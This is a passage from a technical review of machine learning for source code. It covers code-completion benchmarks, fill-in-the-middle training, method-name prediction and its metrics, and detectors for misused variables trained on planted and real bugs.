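| End of a line | 66.3 | 69.3 | 38.9 | 51.8 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| Construct | 53.0 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 37.4 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Block | 28.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |

RoBERTa and the n-gram model had no pre-training. Without pre-training, T5 still scored 61.0, 48.4 and 22.9 on the three kinds of gap in Java, so most of its lead over them comes from its design.

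Some drop in accuracy with length is unavoidable, because one wrong token spoils the whole answer. A model that got each token right 95% of the time, independently, would get five in a row 77% of the time and ten in a row 60% of the time. T5's accuracy fell faster than that. It nearly always restored the last token of a Java line, usually a semicolon or a bracket, but got just over 40% of the five-token endings right. That corresponds to about 83% per token, so the extra tokens were also harder to predict. Short blocks are easier in a similar way. T5 restored more than half of the blocks of up to five tokens, mostly ones like `{ return false; }`, but only about a quarter of those with six to ten.

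The block scores would be even lower on unselected code, because the study left out methods of more than 100 tokens and its two-statement limit excluded 49% of all blocks. On the other hand, exact match counts a correct completion as wrong if it differs from the original code.

T5 was correct in 59% of all cases, but its probability estimates could still make it useful by identifying the answers most likely to be correct. When it assigned its answer a probability above 0.9, the answer was correct 90% of the time, and these answers included 78% of all its correct ones. An editor that displayed only these confident suggestions would offer one about half of the time. Most would be short, as the correct ones averaged three tokens.

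### Type annotations and comments

Programmers often add information that the computer doesn't need, in the form of comments and annotations of data types, such as `x: number`. van Dam, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Enriching Source Code with Contextual Data for Code Completion Models*, expected both to help. They took 704 TypeScript projects and made three versions of the code. One had no annotations, one kept the original annotations (about 31% of those possible), and one had nearly all that the compiler could work out. Three models then completed lines from the code before the cursor. The first three columns of exact-match scores, in percent, are for code without comments:

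| Model | No annotations | Original annotations | Nearly all annotations | No annotations, multi-line comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 65.32 | 58.85 | 59.93 | 69.28 |
| CodeGPT | 63.39 | 60.29 | 61.32 | 66.90 |
| InCoder | 33.26 | 32.00 | 32.01 | 34.89 |

Every model did best without annotations. The researchers suggest that annotations take up space in the limited input that could hold more code. Annotations can also make the rest of a line longer, and so harder to match exactly, but that wouldn't explain why UniXcoder lost about seven points when it had to predict only the next token, which was never part of an annotation. The paper calls the effect small, although a loss of 6.5 points would be noticeable in an editor.

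Multi-line comments raised all three scores, and single-line comments made little difference. Van Dam and colleagues attribute the gain to the English text in the comments. Some comments, such as licence notices, may also have helped by revealing which project a file came from, since files from one project could be in both the training and the test set. The two models they had trained on these projects gained about four points, and InCoder, which they used without further training, gained 1.6.

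### Filling in the middle

A programmer's cursor is usually somewhere inside a file, with code after it as well as before. T5 can use both sides because it has an encoder, but the largest language models are decoders, which draw only on what came earlier. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, removed this limit without changing the network. They changed the order of the training text. Suppose the correct version of `total_length` is a training file:

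```
prefix    def total_length(xs, ys):
              n = len(xs)
middle        m = len(ys)
suffix        return n + m
```

The method, fill-in-the-middle, has four steps:

1. Cut the file at two random places, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Move the middle to the end. Put a special marker before each piece and another at the very end:

```
prefix marker    def total_length(xs, ys): n = len(xs)
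suffix marker    return n + m
middle marker    m = len(ys)
end marker
```

3. Train the decoder on this text in the usual way, predicting every token from those before it. When it reaches `m = len(ys)`, the tokens before it already include `return n + m`.
4. In the editor, send the code before the cursor and the code after it in the same order, finishing with the middle marker. The model then writes until it produces the end marker, which signals that its text joins up with the suffix.

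The example shows why completion in an editor needs the suffix. After `n = len(xs)`, a model without the suffix might reasonably write `return n + len(ys)`, leaving the function with a second return statement that would never run. With `return n + m` in its input, the model has the information it needs to define `m` on the missing line.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without fill-in-the-middle training. This training rearranged half of the documents to teach the models to fill gaps. On both code and ordinary text, the two groups predicted left-to-right text equally well, but the models with fill-in-the-middle training were better at filling gaps. Teaching a finished model to fill gaps took a lot of extra computation, so developers of code models had good reason to include the training from the start. Fill-in-the-middle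 training has become standard in models for editors.

A variant puts the suffix first, then the prefix, then the middle. As the programmer types, only the prefix grows, so the software can keep the keys and values it has already computed for the suffix. This order also gave slightly better completions.

The researchers removed pieces from the solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests, and checked whether the completed programs passed. Some training settings barely changed the prediction error, the usual measure of training progress, but greatly changed the share of programs that passed.

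*Meet in the Middle* (2023) criticizes fill-in-the-middle because a language model tends to rely most on the last few tokens of its input, and the method has to put either the prefix or the suffix far from the gap. The paper also points out that a model trains on only one or a few of the possible cuts in each file. The 24 tokens of `total_length` alone allow 300 different middles.

Random cuts can also fall inside a word and leave the model to continue from `m = le`, whereas programmers mostly want complete expressions or statements. Syntax-aware versions of the method use a parser to choose the middle, much as Ciniselli and colleagues did to choose their test gaps. The syntax tree shapes the training examples, but the network still receives plain text.

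### What developers ask for

All the tests so far hide parts of finished code. To see how well this matches real use, *When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch et al., 2019) compared 15,245 completions that 66 C# programmers had accepted in Visual Studio with an artificial test made by removing random tokens from the same files.

More than half of the random tokens were punctuation, but every real completion was an identifier. The difference remained when the random tokens were limited to identifiers. The best model, an n-gram model that kept updating its counts from the current file and project, had an MRR of 67.4 on random identifiers and 43.5 on real completions. Of the real completions, 57% were method calls, and about half involved code from the programmer's own project. On names from the project, the n-gram model scored 40.5 with updating and 4.5 without it. A recurrent network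 scored only 8.3 even with updating, because it couldn't learn new words.

Counting every completion equally also obscures how unevenly programmers' time is spread across completions. The median completion took less than a second, but the slowest 10% took up more than half of the total time programmers spent on completion. The models performed worst on these slow completions. For those that took longer than three seconds, the n-gram model's MRR was 19.

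The study probably still makes completion look easier than it is. Programmers accepted a suggestion only 24% of the nearly 200,000 times the completion list appeared. In the other cases they kept typing or cancelled, and the right answer is unknown. The sample therefore leaves out every case where Visual Studio had nothing useful to offer.

The models in this study were older than the Transformers above, so its scores are weak evidence about current tools. Its criticism of artificial tests still applies. CodeFill partly addresses this criticism by testing completion after dots and keywords, where its MRR is 11 points lower than on all tokens. Izadi and colleagues also cite a Facebook study in which models trained on real completion events did better than models trained on finished public code.

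A more direct method is to put the models into an editor and record what happens. *Language Models for Code Completion A Practical Evaluation* did this with three public models, covering about two million completions in twelve languages for more than 1,200 users over more than a year. It also manually analyzed 1,690 requests to find out why the models failed. Such records include the failed requests that the Visual Studio data lacked, but they have their own bias, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite it.

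### From the cursor to the whole project

Names defined in the project make up a large share of real completions, which is a strong argument for giving a model more than the current file. When a programmer calls a function from another file, the current file may not contain its name or parameters. Kim and colleagues' models received at most 1,000 nodes of one file, and T5 received a single method, so neither experiment could measure the benefit of context from other files. Repository-level benchmarks measure it by including gaps that a model can fill correctly only with information from other files. A system's score on them depends on how well it finds the relevant files as well as on how well it predicts code.

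Coding agents do more than complete code. They run a language model in a loop in which it can search a project, edit files and run the tests, and by 2026 they routinely write whole changes this way. Evaluators judge these changes by running tests, since two correct changes rarely have the same text. A single wrong token matters less than in code completion, because the agent can use error messages to correct the code. Half-typed programs are also mostly no longer a problem, since an agent can finish a file before parsing it.

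Completion at the cursor remains a separate task from the work of coding agents because suggestions must appear quickly. Izadi and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the industry's limit for a suggestion, and CodeFill took 73 milliseconds. An agent that searches files and runs tests can't respond in that time.

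## Evidence on function naming

A function's name summarizes the function in two or three words, so a naming model needs information from the entire body, while a completion model often needs only the last few lines. Models for this task have changed greatly since 2016, but they are still usually evaluated with much the same metric, word F1.

### How models turn a body into a name

In 2016 Allamanis, Peng and Sutton published a network that predicts a function's name from its body. It slides small learned filters, called convolutions, over the words of the body, and their output sets how much attention each word gets. A decoder produces the name one word at a time and recalculates the attention at every step.

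*code2vec* starts from the syntax tree instead. It breaks a function into pairs of leaves and the path between them. For the statement `x = 7`, one such item is:

```
x   NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr   7
```

The network turns each item into a vector and takes a weighted average of them to get one vector for the function. It then compares this vector with a stored vector for every name in its training data, which covered 14 million Java methods (functions that belong to a class). It can only pick whole names from this data, so it can't produce a new one.

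code2seq, from 2019, keeps the tree paths but processes each one with a recurrent network. Its decoder writes the name word by word and attends to different paths for each word, so it can put known words together into an unfamiliar name.

*Suggesting Natural Method Names to Check Name Consistencies* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2020) presents MNire, a recurrent network that does not use the syntax tree. It takes as input words from the method body, the parameter and return types, and the class name. MNire reached a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 64.3%, compared with 63.1% and 54.4% for code2vec. Of the names it generated, 13.1% did not occur in the training data.

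Chirkova and Troshin's Transformer receives a function's syntax tree with a marker in place of the name, and its decoder chooses the most probable word at each step. They trained it on 523,000 Python or 186,000 JavaScript functions. With sequential relative attention, its F1 was 35.73 for Python and 24.62 for JavaScript. Scores for Java are often above 50, but that doesn't make the older Java models better, because the same model can score much higher in Java than in Python, as the Code Transformer did by 17 points.

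Pre-trained models learn from a large collection of code before researchers adapt them to naming. *Automating Method Naming with Context-Aware Prompt-Tuning* (2023) adapts one that accepts up to 512 tokens and keeps the ten most probable partial names as it generates a name. A general language model needs no training for the task; the user gives it a function without its name and asks it to supply one.

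### What F1 rewards

One function in Chirkova and Troshin's Python test data counts the words in a list of strings:

```python
def ___(seqs):
    dt = {}
    for seq in seqs:
        for word in seq.split():
            if not word in dt:
                dt[word] = 1
            else:
                dt[word] += 1
    return dt
```

Its programmer called it "get dictionary". These are the predictions of their three models for this function and for "count lines", the one that returns the number of lines in a file, with the F1 of each:

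| Input to the model | For "get dictionary" | F1 | For "count lines" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | get dict | 50 | read file | 0 |
| Tree with placeholders for names | get all | 50 | read | 0 |
| Values only | get split | 50 | read file | 0 |

F1 doesn't distinguish the three models on either function. "Get dict" abbreviates the programmer's name, "get all" could describe thousands of functions, and "get split" is wrong, but each shares the word "get" with the answer. The most helpful name for the first function would probably be "count words", which would score zero. "Read file" describes only the first step of the second function, so a low score is fair.

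Precision can also favor names that repeat a correct word. If the programmer's name is `getApple` and a model writes `getGetGetOrange`, three of its four words occur in the real name, which gives a precision of 75%. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* (2022) points out that a user would prefer `getOrange`, which has a precision of 50%. Chirkova and Troshin avoid this problem by counting each word once. The 2022 study also reports ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, so "dict" would get partial credit for "dictionary".

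### Easy names and hard names

In 2019 Jiang, Liu and Jiang tested code2vec on a new dataset and found that the change of data alone made little difference. More realistic test conditions lowered its performance significantly. They then looked at the names it got right:

- 48.3% belonged to getters and setters, short methods that only return or store one value and have names like `getPrice`.
- 19.2% could have been copied from the body.

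Developers also rated how hard it had been to name methods they had written themselves. code2vec rarely gave a correct name for the difficult ones. Overall, a simple set of hand-written rules had 65% higher precision and 22% higher recall than code2vec.

Later work on code2seq supports the same conclusion. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *An empirical study on Java method name suggestion*, report that about 60% of the correct names they examined began with `get`, `set`, `is` or `test`. They also found that in 43% of 2.1 million Java methods, no word of the name appears in the body. On these methods code2seq had an F1 of 38 and a precision of 39%, compared with 67 and 74% on an equally large sample of the others. The 29-point drop in F1 is large, although the paper's discussion calls the decrease slight.

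Some of the remaining 38 points are still impressive, because the model had to get the words from outside the body. It correctly named one method `contains` because a training method with a very similar tree had that name. This also shows the limit of the approach, which works best on functions that many people have already written.

### Reusing the vectors for other tasks

To predict names, code2vec also learns a vector for each of 1.3 million tokens. If these vectors capture what the tokens mean in programs, they should help with other coding tasks. Kang, Bissyandé and Lo tested this in *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings* by adding the vectors to existing systems for three tasks. They compared them with vectors from GloVe, which treats code as ordinary text and learns from how often words occur near each other.

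On comment generation, a recurrent network scored 33.5 BLEU with randomly initialized vectors, 29.3 with code2vec's vectors and 28.1 with GloVe's. This was the best of four set-ups for the random vectors. In two of the other three, code2vec's vectors beat random ones by 1.8 and 4.3 points, so they did not consistently lower the score.

The next task was to identify which of 250 programmers had written a contest program. A recurrent network was right 69% of the time with random vectors, 50% with GloVe and 39% with code2vec. A simpler network that used word frequencies got 77%. Naming a function requires ignoring its author's personal style, so training a model to do that is unlikely to preserve the information needed to identify the author.

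The last task was finding pairs of programs that solve the same problem. The existing tool, which counts shared tokens, found only 1% of the pairs, but 87% of those it reported were correct. With code2vec's vectors, the tool found 45% of the pairs, but only 3% of those it reported were correct. The test used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.8, and a stricter one might have given a better balance between finding pairs and avoiding false reports.

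Kang and colleagues concluded that code2vec's vectors don't transfer readily. That is a fair conclusion about the vectors for single tokens, but the researchers didn't test code2vec's main output, the vector it computes for a whole function.

### Checking names that already exist

A naming model can also be used to find misleading names, by generating a name for a function and flagging the existing name if it is too different. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold at a word overlap of 0.94, so a name of two or three words is flagged for any difference. MNire reproduced the programmer's exact name for only 43.1% of methods, which suggests that many of these flags will be false alarms.

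On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad names, MNire found 93.6% of the bad ones with a precision of 62.7%, which means it also flagged about 56% of the good ones. In real projects, nearly all names are good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic benchmark in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, using 430 Java projects with 2,443 bad names and 1,296,743 good ones. At the same error rates, MNire would find about 2,300 of the bad names but raise about 720,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.3%.

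Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested five systems, including MNire, and found that precision fell sharply as bad names became rarer. They attribute many of the failures to the similarity formula and the quality of the generated names.

Developers have judged such suggestions more favorably. They accepted 73 of 100 proposed renamings in one earlier study and acknowledged 31 of 42 in Nguyen and colleagues' trial. But these rates depend on which suggestions the researchers submitted, and a developer may accept a new name that is merely no worse than the old one.

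### Language models and human ratings

All the scores so far assume that the programmer's name is the right answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization*, tested that assumption. They took 50 Java and 50 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection, and had five language models name them. Six developers with more than five years' experience then rated every name from 1 to 5, with the programmers' own names mixed in at random:

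| Source of the name | Rating, Java | F1, Java | Rating, Python | F1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programmer | 3.53 | – | 3.25 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.37 | 40.59 | 4.13 | 28.04 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.20 | 51.81 | 4.03 | 43.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 4.07 | 44.61 | 3.80 | 31.94 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.70 | 38.07 | 3.70 | 34.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 4.18 | 38.89 | 3.82 | 32.65 |

Every model's names got higher ratings than the originals. In Python, the model that developers liked best had the lowest F1.

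F1 also did badly at ranking the names from any one model. The researchers compared F1 with the developers' ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, and for GPT-4o mini they were 0.02 in Java and 0.01 in Python. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's names were good, which leaves little to rank, but they still differed enough for DeepSeek-Reasoner's ratings of them to have correlations of 0.60 and 0.53 with the developers' ratings.

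These results count against F1 as a measure of name quality, but they don't establish that the models name functions better than programmers do. The models had instructions to be accurate, concise and specific, which are the qualities the developers then rated, and the original programmers had no such instructions. The raters also judged each function on its own, while a programmer names it for a particular project. Nguyen and colleagues found methods with identical bodies but different names, because they served different purposes. For a function that returns `a * 1.2`, `price_with_tax` may be the best name in a shop's software, but a rater who sees only the function would have good reason to mark it down.

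Liu, Sun and colleagues also had the models describe a function in one sentence and then name it from the description alone. Five model judges rated the resulting names 0.08 to 0.32 points higher on average for the four models other than GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's names got slightly worse, by 0.08 in Java and 0.12 in Python, perhaps because a one-sentence summary drops details that this better model was already using.

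### Many good names

Several names can suit one function, so a score such as F1, which compares words with a single reference name, gives some good answers low scores. *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark for naming functions recovered from compiled programs, therefore treats F1 as a lower bound on how much meaning a model has recovered. But F1 can also overstate this, since it gives half marks to a wrong name such as "get split" for sharing a word with the reference. *REFORGE* also lets the model propose several names and counts only the best one. This suits tools that let a person pick from a list, but it overstates how useful the list is, because the scorer chooses using the reference name, which the person doesn't have.

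Semantic similarity scores replace matching words with similar ones. BERTScore, which *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) uses to evaluate names that language models recover for obfuscated code, works in three steps:

1. A language model computes a vector for each piece of the predicted name and of the real one.
2. For each predicted piece, the score takes the highest similarity to any piece of the real name. The average of these is the precision.
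3. The same comparison in the other direction gives the recall.

Suppose the programmer named a function "count lines" and the model predicts "read file". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that "read" has a similarity of 0.5 to "count" and 0.4 to "lines", while "file" has a similarity of 0.3 to "count" and 0.7 to "lines". Precision and recall are then both (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, whereas F1 based on exact word matches would be zero. The higher score reflects the relation between files and lines, but it also means that a name gets credit despite leaving out the counting. Opposites such as `increase` and `decrease` are a greater danger, since words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. If the programmer chose a poor name, resembling it still raises the score.

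*How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?* (2023) uses names that developers changed in connection with code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes into the project, as its reference answers. These names have had some scrutiny, which should make them better references, but only one name per function is still counted as correct.

Developer ratings don't need a reference name, but they are expensive, so Liu, Sun and colleagues' human evaluation covered only 100 functions. They propose using a language model as the judge instead. DeepSeek-Reasoner's judgments matched the developers' ratings of generated names best, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90.

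The judges are also biased. DeepSeek-Reasoner rated its own Python names 4.10 and GPT-4o mini's 3.80, while the developers and the other four judges rated GPT-4o mini's higher. All five judges rated the programmers' names lower than the developers did, with Python ratings between 2.42 and 2.84 compared with the developers' 3.25. A study that relied only on such judges would overstate the models' lead over the original programmers.

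## Evidence on finding and fixing misused variables

Researchers insert most of the training bugs for this task themselves, because a neural network needs hundreds of thousands of examples and nobody has collected that many real variable misuses.

### Planting bugs and training the pointers

In the corrected version of `total_length`, the program reads a variable in four places: `xs` in the second line, `ys` in the third, and `n` and `m` in the last. In each place, a bug planter can substitute any of the three other variables, which gives 12 possible bugs. Eight of them crash on the first call. For example, `return xs + m` tries to add a list to a number. The other four run without complaint and return a wrong total:

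```
n = len(ys)      m = len(xs)      return m + m      return n + n
```

A programmer would notice the eight crashing versions almost immediately, so few bugs like them survive in finished projects. Planting bugs at random still produces one of these versions two times out of three.

Vasic and colleagues describe each planted bug to the network with two lists of zeros and ones. Each list has one entry per token, plus an entry 0 that stands for "no bug". In the buggy `total_length`, the wrong `xs` is token 19 of the 24, so the location list has its only 1 there. The repair list has its 1 at token 6, the parameter `ys`. The network has a location pointer and a repair pointer, and training lowers the sum of their losses:

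```
loss = −log P_location(19) − log P_repair(6)
```

If the location pointer gives token 19 a probability of 0.6 and the repair pointer gives token 6 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20. For the corrected copy of the function, the location pointer should select entry 0. Every buggy function is paired with a corrected copy, so half of the training functions contain a bug. Bugs are much rarer in real code, and this difference causes much of the trouble with these models.

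### From graph networks to GREAT

The earliest model, from 2017, was a GNN that Allamanis and colleagues trained on C# code. It only filled in blanks, with about four variables to choose from at each. It chose correctly 85.5% of the time in projects that had other files in the training data, and 78.2% in unfamiliar projects. A recurrent network that received only the text around the blank scored 50.0% and 28.9%. Most of the GNN's advantage came from edges for data flow and similar relations. It scored 78.4% with these edges alone, compared with 55.3% with only the syntax tree and the order of tokens.

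The two pointers then let a model search a whole function in one pass. Vasic and colleagues compared them with a version of the older method, which blanks out each variable in turn. At its most permissive setting, the older method found and fixed 55.8% of planted bugs in Python functions but correctly classified only 42.2% of clean functions. The pointer model found and fixed 65.7% of the bugs and correctly classified 84.5% of the clean functions.

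Hellendoorn and colleagues kept the pointers and changed the network underneath. They planted up to three bugs per Python function and trained on functions of up to 250 tokens. Joint accuracy is for planted bugs in test functions up to the length shown:

| Model | Joint, 250 tokens | Joint, 1,000 tokens | Parameters | Training, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 44.4 | 42.5 | 4.3M | 31 |
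| Transformer | 67.7 | 63.0 | 3.7M | 42 |
| GNN | 64.0 | 60.9 | 5.5M | 241 |
| GNN and recurrent sandwich | 75.8 | 73.8 | 12.6M | 109 |
| GNN and Transformer sandwich | 74.5 | 71.4 | 10M | 161 |
| GREAT | 76.4 | 73.1 | 7.9M | 120 |

The Transformer, which had no information about the program's structure, beat the GNN in about a sixth of the training time. Hellendoorn and colleagues suspect that it learns to infer many of the connections that the GNN receives as edges. GREAT, which adds those edges to the attention scores, gained another 8.7 points.

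It's less clear how much of that gain comes from the edges. GREAT has twice as many parameters as the Transformer in the table, although the hybrid designs were also ahead when the researchers compared models of similar size. The Transformer also used the basic 2017 design, and adding relative positions might have closed most of the gap without any graph. They added seven points on variable misuse in Python in Chirkova and Troshin's comparison.

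### What happens on real bugs

To check that the models had not just learned the quirks of planted bugs, Hellendoorn and colleagues searched about a million GitHub commits for changes that replaced a single variable in a function. They found 161 functions that were not in the training data, and tested each one before and after the fix. For GREAT, the paper reports a precision of 23.7% and a recall of 36.7%. The numbers work out only if recall is the share of buggy functions that the model flagged (59 of 161) and precision is the share of those in which it also gave the right place and the right variable (14 of 59). These are the results for all the models as counts:

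| Model | Buggy functions flagged, of 161 | Right place and fix, of 161 | Clean functions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 75 | 10 | 52.8% |
| Transformer | 76 | 12 | 62.1% |
| GNN | 68 | 12 | 65.8% |
| GNN and recurrent sandwich | 70 | 20 | 69.6% |
| GNN and Transformer sandwich | 65 | 14 | 75.2% |
| GREAT | 59 | 14 | 70.2% |

GREAT's joint accuracy was under 9% on real bugs, compared with 76.4% on planted ones. The sandwich model with recurrent layers did best, but with so few bugs the difference between 14 and 20 may be due to chance.

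A user who runs such a model over a project has a further problem, because nearly all of the functions are clean. Suppose that 10 functions in 1,000 contain a misused variable. This rate is only for illustration. With GREAT's scores, the alarms would be:

```
clean functions flagged                  990 × 0.298 = 295
buggy functions flagged                   10 × 0.367 = 3.7
alarms that fall on a buggy function     3.7 / 298.7 = 1.2%
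alarms that also give the right fix      0.9 / 298.7 = 0.3%
```

So a programmer would have to check about 80 flagged functions to find one bug. Even this is optimistic, because He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, cite a rate of around one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be on a buggy function.

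Vasic and colleagues had already found the same thing in industrial code. Their test set had 4,592 functions in which a developer later changed one variable, and 41,672 others from the same files. The model fixed 727 of the changed functions, a joint accuracy of 15.8%, and raised about 13,600 false alarms on the others. About one in ten functions in the test set was buggy, far more than in ordinary code.

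### BugLab

If random bugs are too easy, a second model can learn to plant harder ones. This is the idea of BugLab, which Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, tested on Python. One model, the selector, plants bugs, and another, the detector, finds and repairs them. Besides misused variables, the selector can swap the arguments of a call, change an operator such as `<`, or change a common constant such as `True` or 0. Training repeats three steps:

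1. The selector assigns a probability to every change it could make to a function, and the system samples five of these changes.
2. The detector trains to undo each change, and to answer "no bug" for the original function.
3. The sampled change that gave the detector its highest loss becomes the selector's training target.

Suppose the detector always catches `return xs + m` but often misses `n = len(ys)`. The selector then learns to plant more bugs like the second one. Formally, the detector D minimises the average loss that the selector S tries to maximise:

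```
max over S, min over D:   average of loss_D(function with a bug planted by S)
```

After training, only the detector is useful. To test it, the researchers searched all 285,000 projects in Python's public package index for commits whose only change to a file was one of these small edits. One of them read about 9,000 candidates and kept 2,374 real bug fixes, of which 54% were variable misuses. The table gives joint accuracy across all bug types. The last row adds rewrites that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables or deleting comments.

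| Training of the detector | GNN, planted | GREAT, planted | GNN, real | GREAT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| New random bugs throughout | 69.4 | 63.9 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Bugs from the selector | 69.6 | 64.0 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Selector and harmless rewrites | 70.3 | 65.3 | 26.4 | 23.2 |

On planted bugs, nearly all the improvement comes from a constant supply of new bugs, and using a selector to choose which ones to plant adds at most 0.2 points. On real bugs, the selector adds about three points, which is useful but still leaves about three-quarters of them unfixed. The selector also produced hard bugs more often than realistic ones. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its choices and 12% of the real bugs, while wrong comparison operators made up 7% of its choices and 17% of the real bugs.

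The researchers then ran their best detector on popular Python packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Nineteen were real bugs that nobody had reported to them. The researchers submitted eleven fixes, and developers had accepted six by the time of the paper. One of the bugs was the same mistake as in the `total_length` example. The code checked that `write_partition` had a value and stored it, then checked `write_partition` again before storing `read_partitions`.

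The other 981 warnings were wrong, and the paper calls this a false-positive rate of about 98%, meaning the share of warnings that are false. The 29.8% for GREAT in the earlier test is a different measure, the share of clean functions that get a warning. Most of the false warnings were about constants for which several values are equally good, such as the number of times a program retries a network request.

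Some of the false warnings come from the method itself. Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` always give the same answer. The selector may change one into the other, and BugLab then trains the detector to treat a correct line as a bug. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains one language model to plant bugs in whole projects and another to fix them. It uses only planted bugs that pass checks that run the code, which can filter out changes that make no difference. A simple contest can also fail because the planted bugs become too shallow. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one language model plays both roles, and with plain instructions its planted bugs became superficial one-line changes.

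### Why the graph network overtook GREAT

In 2020 tests on planted bugs, GREAT scored 12 points higher than the GNN. In the BugLab experiments, with a fixed set of random bugs, the GNN scored 11 points higher than GREAT. A faulty copy of GREAT doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because the BugLab team's version matched the original's scores on the original data. The number of layers doesn't seem to explain it either, because the team tried GREAT with five to ten layers and got scores between 43.3 and 51.0 with no trend.

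A better explanation may be that the two tests covered different bugs, and GREAT did especially badly on kinds that the 2020 test didn't include. In the best BugLab models, the GNN located 85.0% of planted argument swaps and GREAT located 65.5%. For wrong Boolean operators (`and` and `or`), the GNN located 71.8% and GREAT 43.6%. The gap was smaller for variable misuse, where the GNN located 84.9% and GREAT 78.2%.

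The amount of training data also mattered. When trained on new bugs throughout instead of a fixed set, GREAT gained 12.9 points and the GNN 7.0, which halved the gap between them. GREAT seems to have overfitted the fixed set.

The GNN also received more information. Its graph had nodes for syntax, for inferred data types, for the documentation of called functions, and one for each variable, linked to all the places that use it. GREAT received only the tokens, with the relations moved onto them. Allamanis and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, along with trouble on long inputs, and two other studies support it:

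- *Learning Graph Structure With A Finite-State Automaton Layer* (2020) gave a GNN and a Transformer with relational attention the same syntax-tree graph for variable misuse. The Transformer scored higher in all eight comparisons, by between 0.1 and 6.7 points.
- Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, used BugLab's kind of graph but only what they could extract from a single function, without its surroundings. On planted bugs the GNN then scored 66.1, behind GREAT at 70.8 and the plain Transformer at 74.0.

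None of these experiments changed just one factor at a time, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed. For three years, researchers ranked designs mainly by planted bugs, where differences of ten points were common, but most of those differences disappeared on the bugs that programmers actually make. On real bugs, Richter and Wehrheim measured 18.2 for the GNN and 19.0 for both GREAT and the plain Transformer. In the BugLab table, the 11-point gap shrinks to 3.2 points on real bugs, and to 0.2 with the selector.

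### Training on real bugs

Real bugs differ from planted ones and are also much rarer, and He et al. measured the two effects separately. They fine-tuned a Transformer pretrained on a large collection of Python code to detect variable misuse. It was nearly perfect on planted bugs. Replacing these with real bugs lowered precision by 7 percentage points and recall by 56. Adding clean functions in realistic numbers then cut precision to 3%.

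Their remedy is to train in two phases. The model first learns from 147,000 planted bugs and as many clean functions. It then trains on 626 real bugs from GitHub commits among 119,000 clean functions. The test set had 336 real bugs and 61,539 clean functions from other projects:

| Training | Alarms | Alarms on a buggy function | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 | 3.4% | 35.4% |
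| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | about 1,430 | 81 | 5.7% | 24.1% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs made rare | 59 | 21 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs made rare | 71 | 46 | 64.8% | 13.7% |

Most of the gain in precision comes from showing the model how rare bugs are, since the gain already appears in the fourth row, where training uses no real bugs. Using real bugs in the second phase more than doubles the number of bugs found. Training on real bugs alone fails completely, because 626 examples are too few to learn from and a model that never reports a bug is nearly always right.

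Raising fewer alarms would improve precision in any model, so He and colleagues also measured average precision, which combines the results at every alarm threshold. It rose from 7.4 to 21.0 as they increased the share of clean functions in the second phase from half to the real proportion, so the model got better at telling buggy functions from clean ones.

In the usual design, the location pointer uses one set of probabilities to decide both whether there is a bug and where it is. He et al. also added a separate output for deciding whether there is a bug. Without the separate output, precision fell from 64.8% to 49.5% at about the same recall.

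In the test set, about one function in 180 had a bug, which is still far more than one in 2,000. But the researchers also ran the detector on the latest versions of 1,118 other projects, where it gave 427 warnings about misused variables. They read 100 of these and found 50 bugs, ten lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. A programmer could use a tool that is right half the time, though this one misses about 86% of the bugs.

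Applying the second phase to BugLab's GNN made it report too few bugs to be useful. It raised three alarms on the 61,875 test functions, and two were correct.

Richter and Wehrheim had far more real bugs, about 33,000 fixes from GitHub. Their model, RealiT, is a Transformer with relative positions. It trains on up to 100 planted bugs per function and then on the real fixes. On 2,028 of the real bugs from the BugLab test set, it had a joint accuracy of 39.0%. The best of the older designs, GREAT, scored 19.0% after training only on planted bugs. RealiT itself scored 25.1% without the real fixes:

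| Training | Joint, real bugs | Joint, planted bugs | Clean functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, then real fixes | 39.0 | 67.1 | 29.5% |
| Planted bugs only | 25.1 | 77.4 | 33.4% |
| Real fixes only | 12.7 | 2.4 | 19.3% |

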